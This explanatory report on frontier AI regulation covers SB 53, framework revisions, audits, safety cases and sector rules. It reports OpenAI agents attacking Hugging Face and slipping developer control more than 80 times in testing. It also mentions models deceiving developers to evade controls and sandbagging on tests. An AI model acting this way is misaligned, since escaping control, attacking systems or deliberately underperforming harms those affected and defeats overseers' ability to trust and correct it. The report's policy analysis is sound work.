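In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The group's founder thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law required so little, essentially that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Whoever was right, a company can avoid a similar dispute by rewriting the ambiguous wording in its framework.

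SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its safety framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. The FRONTIER Act has the same 30-day rule, though its federal minimum would limit how far a company could weaken its framework.

Companies had already weakened their frameworks when the documents were voluntary. OpenAI's April 2025 revision added the clause about competitors and removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracked. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders. The largest retreat of the three came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argued that pausing would not make the world safer if less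 careful developers carried on.

Some revisions strengthen a framework. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, for example, added harmful manipulation to its list of risks. Some weakening may also be reasonable, since a promise made in 2023 could turn out to require a test that doesn't work. A rule against ever weakening a framework would probably make companies more cautious about what they put in one. But the three retreats show that a developer can lower its standard at about the time the standard becomes a burden, and a law that requires only a published explanation won't prevent this.

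A company can also keep its strongest promises out of the document that the law enforces. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its better-known policy as voluntary. The duty to "comply with" a framework then applies to the compliance document, although the ban on misleading statements could still cover statements in the voluntary policy. California therefore probably could not have objected to the February revision.

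### Outside ratings

Several groups grade the frameworks or the companies behind them, and have given them low marks. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting practices that others already used. Almost none had set a numerical limit on risk or a clear point at which they would pause development.

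The criteria closely follow a framework that SaferAI itself had published earlier that year, so a low score partly measures disagreement with SaferAI. A company might have good reasons not to state a risk limit that nobody can verify. The gap between 35% and 52% is more informative because it depends less on an ideal that no company has met.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades companies on their overall safety practices, including their frameworks. In its December 2025 grades, no company scored above a C+. Both sets of ratings predate most of the legal duties and Anthropic's 2026 revision, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the laws. If the laws work by exposing weak frameworks to public criticism, scores should rise over the next few years.

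### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper safeguards despite knowing they were dangerous, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions.

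The complaint's caption names two laws that are older and broader than SB 53, even though SB 53 seems to forbid exactly this, a developer breaking its own safety policy. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. A breach of SB 53 could count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the state doesn't need to prove a breach to win. It can argue that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing deceived people, whatever its framework said.

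The remedies also differ. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter far more than the fines.

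OpenAI disputes the suit's framing. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

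The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, which may not have required OpenAI to report one of the most serious failures of control so far. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face, but the reported damage was to computer systems, not people. Another category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, might cover some of what the agents did, but only if their conduct also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

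The attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. For any incident that injured no one, SB 53 would have required a report only if another of its categories applied. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model to the federal government within 72 hours. That deadline still depends on the developer noticing the incident, and OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after it began.

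The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking information about the incident. Under the federal bill, state attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue for penalties. The bill would also preserve generally applicable state laws, so a suit like California's could probably still go ahead. However, a developer might argue that the state was using a general law to impose the kind of safety duty that Congress had reserved for itself.

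A separate case threatens the publication duties. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad appeals court ruling could undo other AI disclosure laws as well. Losing the publication duties would weaken SB 53 more than it would older management rules, because California depends largely on outsiders to read the frameworks and notice when a company departs from them. Meat inspectors could read a plant's food-safety plan even if the plant had not published it.

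## Outside checks on AI developers

Journalists and customers can learn what a developer has promised from its published safety framework, but they usually can't tell whether the company keeps its promises or whether the promises are strong enough. A **compliance audit** is an outside check of whether a company did what its own framework or the law requires. An **adequacy assessment** is an outside judgment of whether the company's measures make the risk acceptably low.

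### Passing the audit and failing the assessment

Suppose a developer's framework requires 50 outside experts to spend two hours each trying to get a new model's help with a chemical weapon. The developer may release the model if five or fewer succeed. Three succeed, a senior manager approves the release, and the developer files the records. A compliance auditor checks the experts' qualifications, the test logs and the approval, and finds that the developer followed its framework.

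An adequacy assessor would ask whether two hours is a realistic test, since a terrorist group could keep trying for months. If the assessor gives 50 similar experts two weeks each and 30 succeed, the developer fails the assessment even though it did everything it had promised. Conversely, a developer with excellent safeguards can fail a compliance audit by skipping a review that its framework requires.

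Illinois has the only US AI law that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and examines internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the developer's framework have enough authority to carry it out. The audits check companies against their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor could object to a framework that omits one of the ten required topics, but has no standard for rejecting a danger threshold as too high. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but negotiators dropped it from the RAISE Act amid heavy industry lobbying.

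Illinois officials may not see everything the auditor finds. The developer publishes a redacted report and sends the state the same version. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to read the unredacted report.

The federal FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies licensed by the government, would carry out the adequacy assessments, but only for very large developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because IVOs would judge whether a framework would be adequate if the company followed it properly.

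The bill sets an unusual standard for "adequate" mitigation, which Rep. Trahan's office summarizes as ensuring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects $300 billion in benefits from a model and a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, although many people would refuse that gamble. A fixed risk tolerance, such as the one SaferAI proposes, could rule the model out. The IVO would also need to forecast a model's economic benefits, which takes very different skills from testing it for dangerous abilities.

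### What an auditor needs to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while its staff use a version with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers. A small change to a filter can make earlier test results obsolete. A company may also secure its public service but leave the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards.

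Brundage and colleagues list what an auditor needs beyond a login: versions of the model with the safeguards switched off, test logs, incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors may also need an account of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed training run. The paper sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor can verify without relying on the company's word.

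| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Limited** | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
| **2: Moderate** | Months; partial access to the model's internals, logs, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
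| **3: High** | Several years; full access to models and records, continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system itself | Several million dollars a year |
| **4: Very high** | Continuous; also hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

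The levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the developer, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought neither of the top two levels was feasible yet. They say that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did one of the first level 1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

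The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies that can afford to build a frontier model. Many of the paper's authors work at organizations that already assess AI models and might gain from greater demand, so their view that the industry needs more audits warrants some caution. Their list of what a limited audit can miss is more convincing, because it describes weaknesses in the kind of work some of them now do.

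Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the developer changes something those conclusions depend on. Illinois requires only an annual audit, and a developer might release several models between audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

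### Building and attacking a safety case

An adequacy assessor has to decide what the evidence proves. A safety case, the structured argument for safety that other hazardous industries have long used, makes this easier by laying out each step. Suppose a developer claims that offering a model through its website won't give amateurs a realistic chance of shutting down a power grid. Its case might have four steps:

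1. An amateur would need the model to complete certain difficult tasks, according to grid engineers.
2. The model failed at those tasks in all 200 attempts.
3. The tests brought out the model's full ability, since an outside team with better tools got the same result.
4. The model won't gain the ability later, because users can't retrain it and the company repeats the tests before adding any new tool.

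A critic can attack a step directly, for instance by getting the model to complete one of the tasks. The critic can also attack the link between the evidence and the claim. If the model recognized the test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, 200 failures prove very little. Finally, the critic can look for a missing step. This case assumes that the model stays on the company's servers, so the developer needs a fifth claim, with evidence, that nobody can steal it.

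Even a good argument can leave a lot of doubt. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 81%. The chance of a catastrophe could be lower than 19%, because the grid could be safe even if a step is wrong, but the argument is still weak support for a claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

The example is an inability argument, which relies on the model being too weak to do the harm. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish this from arguments that safeguards would contain a capable model, and from arguments that a capable model would behave well even without them. As models improve, developers will have to rely more on the other two kinds of argument, which are harder to test.

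*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer. A company would have to show that its activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator, and failing to find a danger would not be enough. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from company practices such as security and emergency planning.

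Nobody can yet provide strong evidence for some of the claims that affirmative safety requires, especially claims about rare failures that attackers seek out. A strict regulator might therefore have to reject every highly capable model, while a lenient one might accept expert opinion presented as proof. How much doubt a regulator accepts determines which models a company can build, so affirmative safety is more than a technical standard.

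Safety engineers have also criticized current practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Aerospace engineers argue that an engine is safe because of choices they made throughout its design, with tests as only part of the evidence, whereas AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that gave evidence for a claim of "no risk" of novel cyberattacks but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They warn of "paper safety", where people write a safety case to justify a decision already made.

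The criticism about timing seems right, because the attack on Hugging Face happened before any release. The comparison with aerospace is less helpful for deciding what to do instead, because developers can't predict a model's abilities from their training choices as well as engineers can predict a turbine blade's strength.

### Who should do the checking

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They propose a body to inspect AI auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron.

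The FRONTIER Act would use government licences to make assessors more independent. Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists, developed and promotes the IVO model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the bill's June draft, which made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, responsible for licensing. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives that responsibility to the new Under Secretary of Commerce. To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

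An IVO would have limited power over the developer. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to recommendations, but the bill sets no fine for failing an assessment. Regulations could make corrections compulsory, and the IVO would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary to persuade small organizations to assess the riskiest models, but it leaves losing its licence as almost the only penalty an IVO would face for careless work.

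The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to an "aggressive auditing regime" in the bill's June draft. By contrast, Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the bill still lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. A top OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

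In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set required outcomes and license private regulators to supervise AI companies. Each company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Competition among the regulators should reward those that find cheaper or better ways to reach the outcomes, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that fails.

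The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results, but even a lax regulator could go many years without a catastrophe.

Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the paper on regulating AI companies as entities, proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. This gives companies a reason to join without requiring them to, but it also reduces the pressure from liability to prevent misuse. Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball, warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection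 is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a model and even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented it.

A government body could do the checking itself and would have no client to please. British and American government testers have already found problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. Their own figures weaken the first objection, at least for Britain. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, making it larger than METR or Apollo Research, two leading private assessors.

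### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat already required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe working with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 factories to a new audit system for two years, while the other 240 stayed under the old one.

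Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Separate technical teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with the biggest reductions among the worst polluters.

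Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest people. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the new way of paying auditors.

AI proposals copy only parts of this package.

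| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat's new system** | Random assignment | Common pool | Separate technical teams |
| **Illinois audits** | Developer | Developer | Nobody, under the law's audit rules |
| **FRONTIER Act's IVOs** | Developer, from licensed bodies | Left to regulations | Officials can order another assessment |
| **Regulatory markets** | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Government monitors outcomes |
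| **Brundage and colleagues, level 3** | Not specified | Someone other than the developer | An oversight body can inspect the audit |

Ball's scheme also lets developers choose their certifier. Brundage and colleagues come closest to the Gujarat design. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay for audits, and their level 4 calls for several independently selected teams. They don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence on which works best.

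A compliance audit could adopt the Gujarat features fairly easily, since a second team can rerun a sample of tests and compare the results. Using them in an adequacy assessment is harder because nobody can measure the true chance of an AI catastrophe the way Gujarat's inspectors could remeasure the smoke from a chimney, so a regulator can't pay assessors based on their accuracy. It could still compare the judgments of two independent teams and investigate large differences.

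The shortage of assessors is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI safety. They think this field could grow enough to cover most developers at the lower levels, partly by recruiting academics, but couldn't immediately meet demand for the highest levels. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, which should disqualify them from leading audits of those companies.

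Having few potential clients also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other fields, auditors often consider their independence threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, all paying equal fees, would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. The United States has only five to ten such developers, so even an auditor that worked for all of them might exceed these limits. A common pool would reduce this dependence, and random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but both would work better with more auditors.

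The FRONTIER Act's assessment duty would begin up to a year after the government first licenses an IVO able to take on a client. If no organization qualified, very large developers would need only the compliance audit.

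## Rules written for each sector

Framework laws and audits put the duty on the company that builds a model. Sector-specific regulation starts from a harm in a particular field. Regulators trace the steps that lead to the harm, look for points where somebody could stop it, and put the duty on whoever controls those points, even if that person or company has nothing to do with AI.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to imitate a finance director's voice and phones an employee to order an urgent transfer of $2 million. The developer could make the model refuse to copy real people's voices, the employer could require a second person to approve large transfers, and the bank could hold a first payment to an unknown account for a day. The developer's safeguard fails if the criminal switches to another model, while the bank's delay works whichever model the criminal uses, and against a human impersonator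 too. A financial regulator already supervises the bank, so it could order the delay through a rule that doesn't mention AI.

### Four premises

The case for relying on sector rules has four premises:

1. The harm an AI system does depends mostly on its use.
2. Most serious harms have to pass through something other than the model, such as a payment, a prescription or a delivery of materials.
3. A field's regulator knows these points, and the firms that control them, better than a new AI regulator would.
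4. Existing law already covers much of the harm.

On this view, governments should control AI mainly through the regulators they already have, and write new rules only where existing rules leave a gap.

Coglianese and Crum's example of a restaurant's AI model supports the first premise, because the same model is harmless when it takes orders but potentially deadly when it answers questions about allergens. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize the approach, accept part of the fourth. They don't want rules on use to be the main way of controlling frontier AI, but they note that identity fraud and many other foreseeable misuses are already illegal. Laws against misuse mostly help after the harm is done, so the approach depends on finding a point where someone can prevent it, which is much easier in some fields than in others.

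### Medicine: software that changes and software that prescribes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software sold to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the agency. This requirement works better for devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, than for software that its maker retrains every few months.

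In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without seeking permission again. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

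For example, a firm might sell software that marks possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner and release each new version that finds at least 92% of the strokes in a test set and raises no more false alarms than the old version. The firm would need a new submission for the software to look for tumours as well. The arrangement combines advance permission, a performance rule and a management duty, and it works because the task is narrow enough to define a good result.

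It would be harder to apply to a device built on a general-purpose model. The device maker may rent the model from a frontier developer and not know what changed in the latest update. It can insist on a frozen version, but then it misses any security fixes.

States decide who may practise medicine. On October 5, 2026, a pilot approved by Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Nolla's system can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision loosens as it treats more people.

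| Patients | What the physician does | Error rate ruled out if the physician finds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | Above about 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | Above about 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the rule of three, at 95% confidence, to all the patients reviewed so far. The pilot can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system harmed one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing even one case among the first 500 would be about 39%. The short list of drugs therefore probably protects patients more than the review does, since an unsuitable acne cream usually does far less damage than a wrong dose of a blood thinner. If Utah extended the same review schedule to riskier drugs, 500 patients would be too few.

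The figures also depend on the physician noticing every error. Someone who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may not check the next one carefully, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. The state could test for this by slipping a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the queue.

### Banking: old guidance and new models

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to spot suspicious payments. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, test them before use and have people independent of the builders challenge them. This is management-based regulation within a single sector, though it takes the form of guidance.

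In April 2026, regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, for example by negotiating with customers. The agencies excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker). The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so it applies to a bank's conventional credit-scoring model.

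The omission counts against the third premise, because regulators with decades of knowledge of banking did not yet know what to ask for in the newest systems. Those systems are still regulated, since a bank must operate safely whatever software it uses. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. It adds that they won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, only for poor risk management linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

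UK regulators chose not to treat new kinds of AI separately. The model-risk principles of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, cover all types of model, according to slides from the Bank's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025). Breeden and Woods, two senior officials at the Bank, wrote to the finance minister that most firms at its AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Regulated firms often say this, so it is weak evidence that the principles are sufficient.

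Frontier models also threaten banks that don't use them, because attackers can. On May 15, 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They judged that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled human could achieve in cyberattacks, and do it faster, more cheaply and on a greater scale. They wanted firms to take several steps:

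- Boards and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to set strategy, and spending should reflect the danger from old systems that suppliers no longer support.
- Firms should find and fix security flaws faster and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate.
- They should know which outside software and services they depend on, including open-source code.
- They should limit what an intruder can reach, consider AI-enabled defences, and be able to recover quickly.

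According to a note at the end, the statement is not meant to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) nonetheless reads it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. The statement follows the sector-specific method closely. The work falls to banks, because they control their own patching and backups, and the statement places no expectations on the companies whose models create the threat.

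The authorities returned to the subject in November with a set of non-binding practices, warning that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that more capable AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download, were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control. The Bank will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 stress test of firms' ability to withstand disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test should provide better evidence than the guidance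 does, because firms will have to show how they would cope.

### Biology: checking orders for DNA

Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus from its published genetic sequence would need the DNA, and most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If an order looks worrying, staff ask what it is for and can refuse to fill it. These checks are the same whether the customer got help from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

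Screening therefore adds protection that doesn't depend on any developer. If a model's safeguards stopped 90% of would-be attackers, and screening independently stopped 90% of the rest, only 1% would get past both. But the two barriers aren't fully independent, because a model that helps someone choose a sequence might also help them avoid detection. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that they had used AI protein-design software to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, and that screening tools could not reliably detect the new versions. They then worked with suppliers on a patch that greatly improved detection, although about 3% of the variants most likely to keep working still got through.

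The larger weakness is incomplete coverage. Even if 95% of suppliers screened well, a determined attacker would look for the other 5%. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The US government's 2024 screening framework applied only to purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

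The FDA and the bank supervisors could build on their existing powers over particular firms. But no agency licensed DNA suppliers, so officials who wanted DNA screening had to work through research grants. The second premise holds well in biology, because an attacker needs materials from someone else, but the third is much weaker. Screening also does nothing about biological weapons that don't require made-to-order DNA.

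### How the UK and the EU divide the work

The UK adopted the sector-led approach as national policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it from a 2018 position that existing regulators should govern AI at the point of use. In a 2022 policy paper, the government asked those regulators to coordinate, to prefer guidance to new duties, and to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. The last instruction makes sense for a regulator with a small budget, but a catastrophe that has never happened is hypothetical to every regulator, so probably none of them would work on it.

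The UK government admitted in 2021 that regulators might contradict one another or impose overlapping duties. Four regulators had already set up a forum to coordinate on digital issues. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, ministers worried that this wasn't enough, and in 2023 they created what is now the AI Security Institute to study the most advanced models. They did not regulate the companies developing those models. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate them but had not done so by mid-2025, when Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI, alongside the sector regulators.

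The EU's AI Act is a horizontal law, but it decides which systems are high-risk largely by sector. One group consists of AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts. The other covers uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and some insurance
- policing
- migration
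- justice and elections

Existing authorities do much of the enforcement. For a bank's high-risk system, for example, the Act gives the job to the national financial supervisor.

| AI system | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads medical scans | Medical device law | Medical device law, plus high-risk duties from August 2, 2028 |
| Credit scoring | Existing financial, equality and data protection law | Similar existing laws, plus high-risk duties from December 2, 2027 |
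| Sorting job applications | Equality and data protection law | Similar existing laws, plus high-risk duties from December 2, 2027 |
| A frontier model before anyone uses it | Testing by the AI Security Institute if the developer agrees | Binding duties on the developer, enforced by the AI Office |

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Until they start, hospitals and employers in the EU, like those in the UK, are governed mainly by older sector and general laws, although the Act bans a few AI practices outright. As of December 2026, the main practical difference between the two systems is therefore how they treat frontier developers.

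### What twenty jurisdictions have done

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined how places without a frontier developer govern general-purpose AI. Their sample includes the UK, the EU, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, and excludes the United States and China. They searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to July 30, 2026, for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting.

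One study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Half the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. About a quarter of both the documents and the provisions were specific to a single sector, such as finance, health or elections. Nearly four in five of the 144 bodies involved existed before they were given work on AI, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators.

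Financial guidance was stronger than its legal form suggests. None of the five financial documents was a statute, yet they contained 15 of the sample's 55 non-binding provisions backed by an enforcement body. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the relationship between a supervisor and the firms it licenses. A bank that ignores guidance can expect questions at its next meeting with the supervisor. An expert reviewer told them that a bank in the United Arab Emirates could lose its licence for ignoring central bank guidance. This supports the claim that sector regulators can act quickly without waiting for a legislature.

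Only 25 of the 97 sector-specific provisions applied to AI providers, and only four of those, all unenforceable, concerned testing the general-purpose model itself. The UK had 44 provisions, 12 of them binding. All 12 came from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none put a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to test their models, although South Korea did require some risk assessment.

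The survey is less useful for judging how much protection people have. It records what documents require, and only interviews could show whether anyone obeys them. It also leaves out laws that don't mention AI-related harms, such as an ordinary fraud statute, so it can't test the premise that existing law covers much of the problem. Schwab and colleagues took some of their criteria from the EU's AI Act, and they acknowledge that this helps explain why the EU scores best. The finding about model developers is more reliable because it rests on the absence of a specific duty that the researchers looked for in every jurisdiction.

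### When one model enters every sector

A hospital, a bank and a power company may all use the same general-purpose model. If each regulator examined it separately, the developer could face a dozen versions of the same test, and each regulator would need scarce experts to run it. Small firms could suffer most from inconsistent rules. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026), a review of 45 studies, identifies fragmented regulation and heavy burdens on smaller firms as common problems. Many of those studies were case studies or policy analyses that didn't measure the cost.

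The opposite problem is that nobody examines the model, because each regulator looks only at its own firms. Those firms can test how the model performs in their work but usually can't inspect its training. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If many firms depend on the same supplier, one flaw could disrupt them all at once, however carefully each had managed its own risks.

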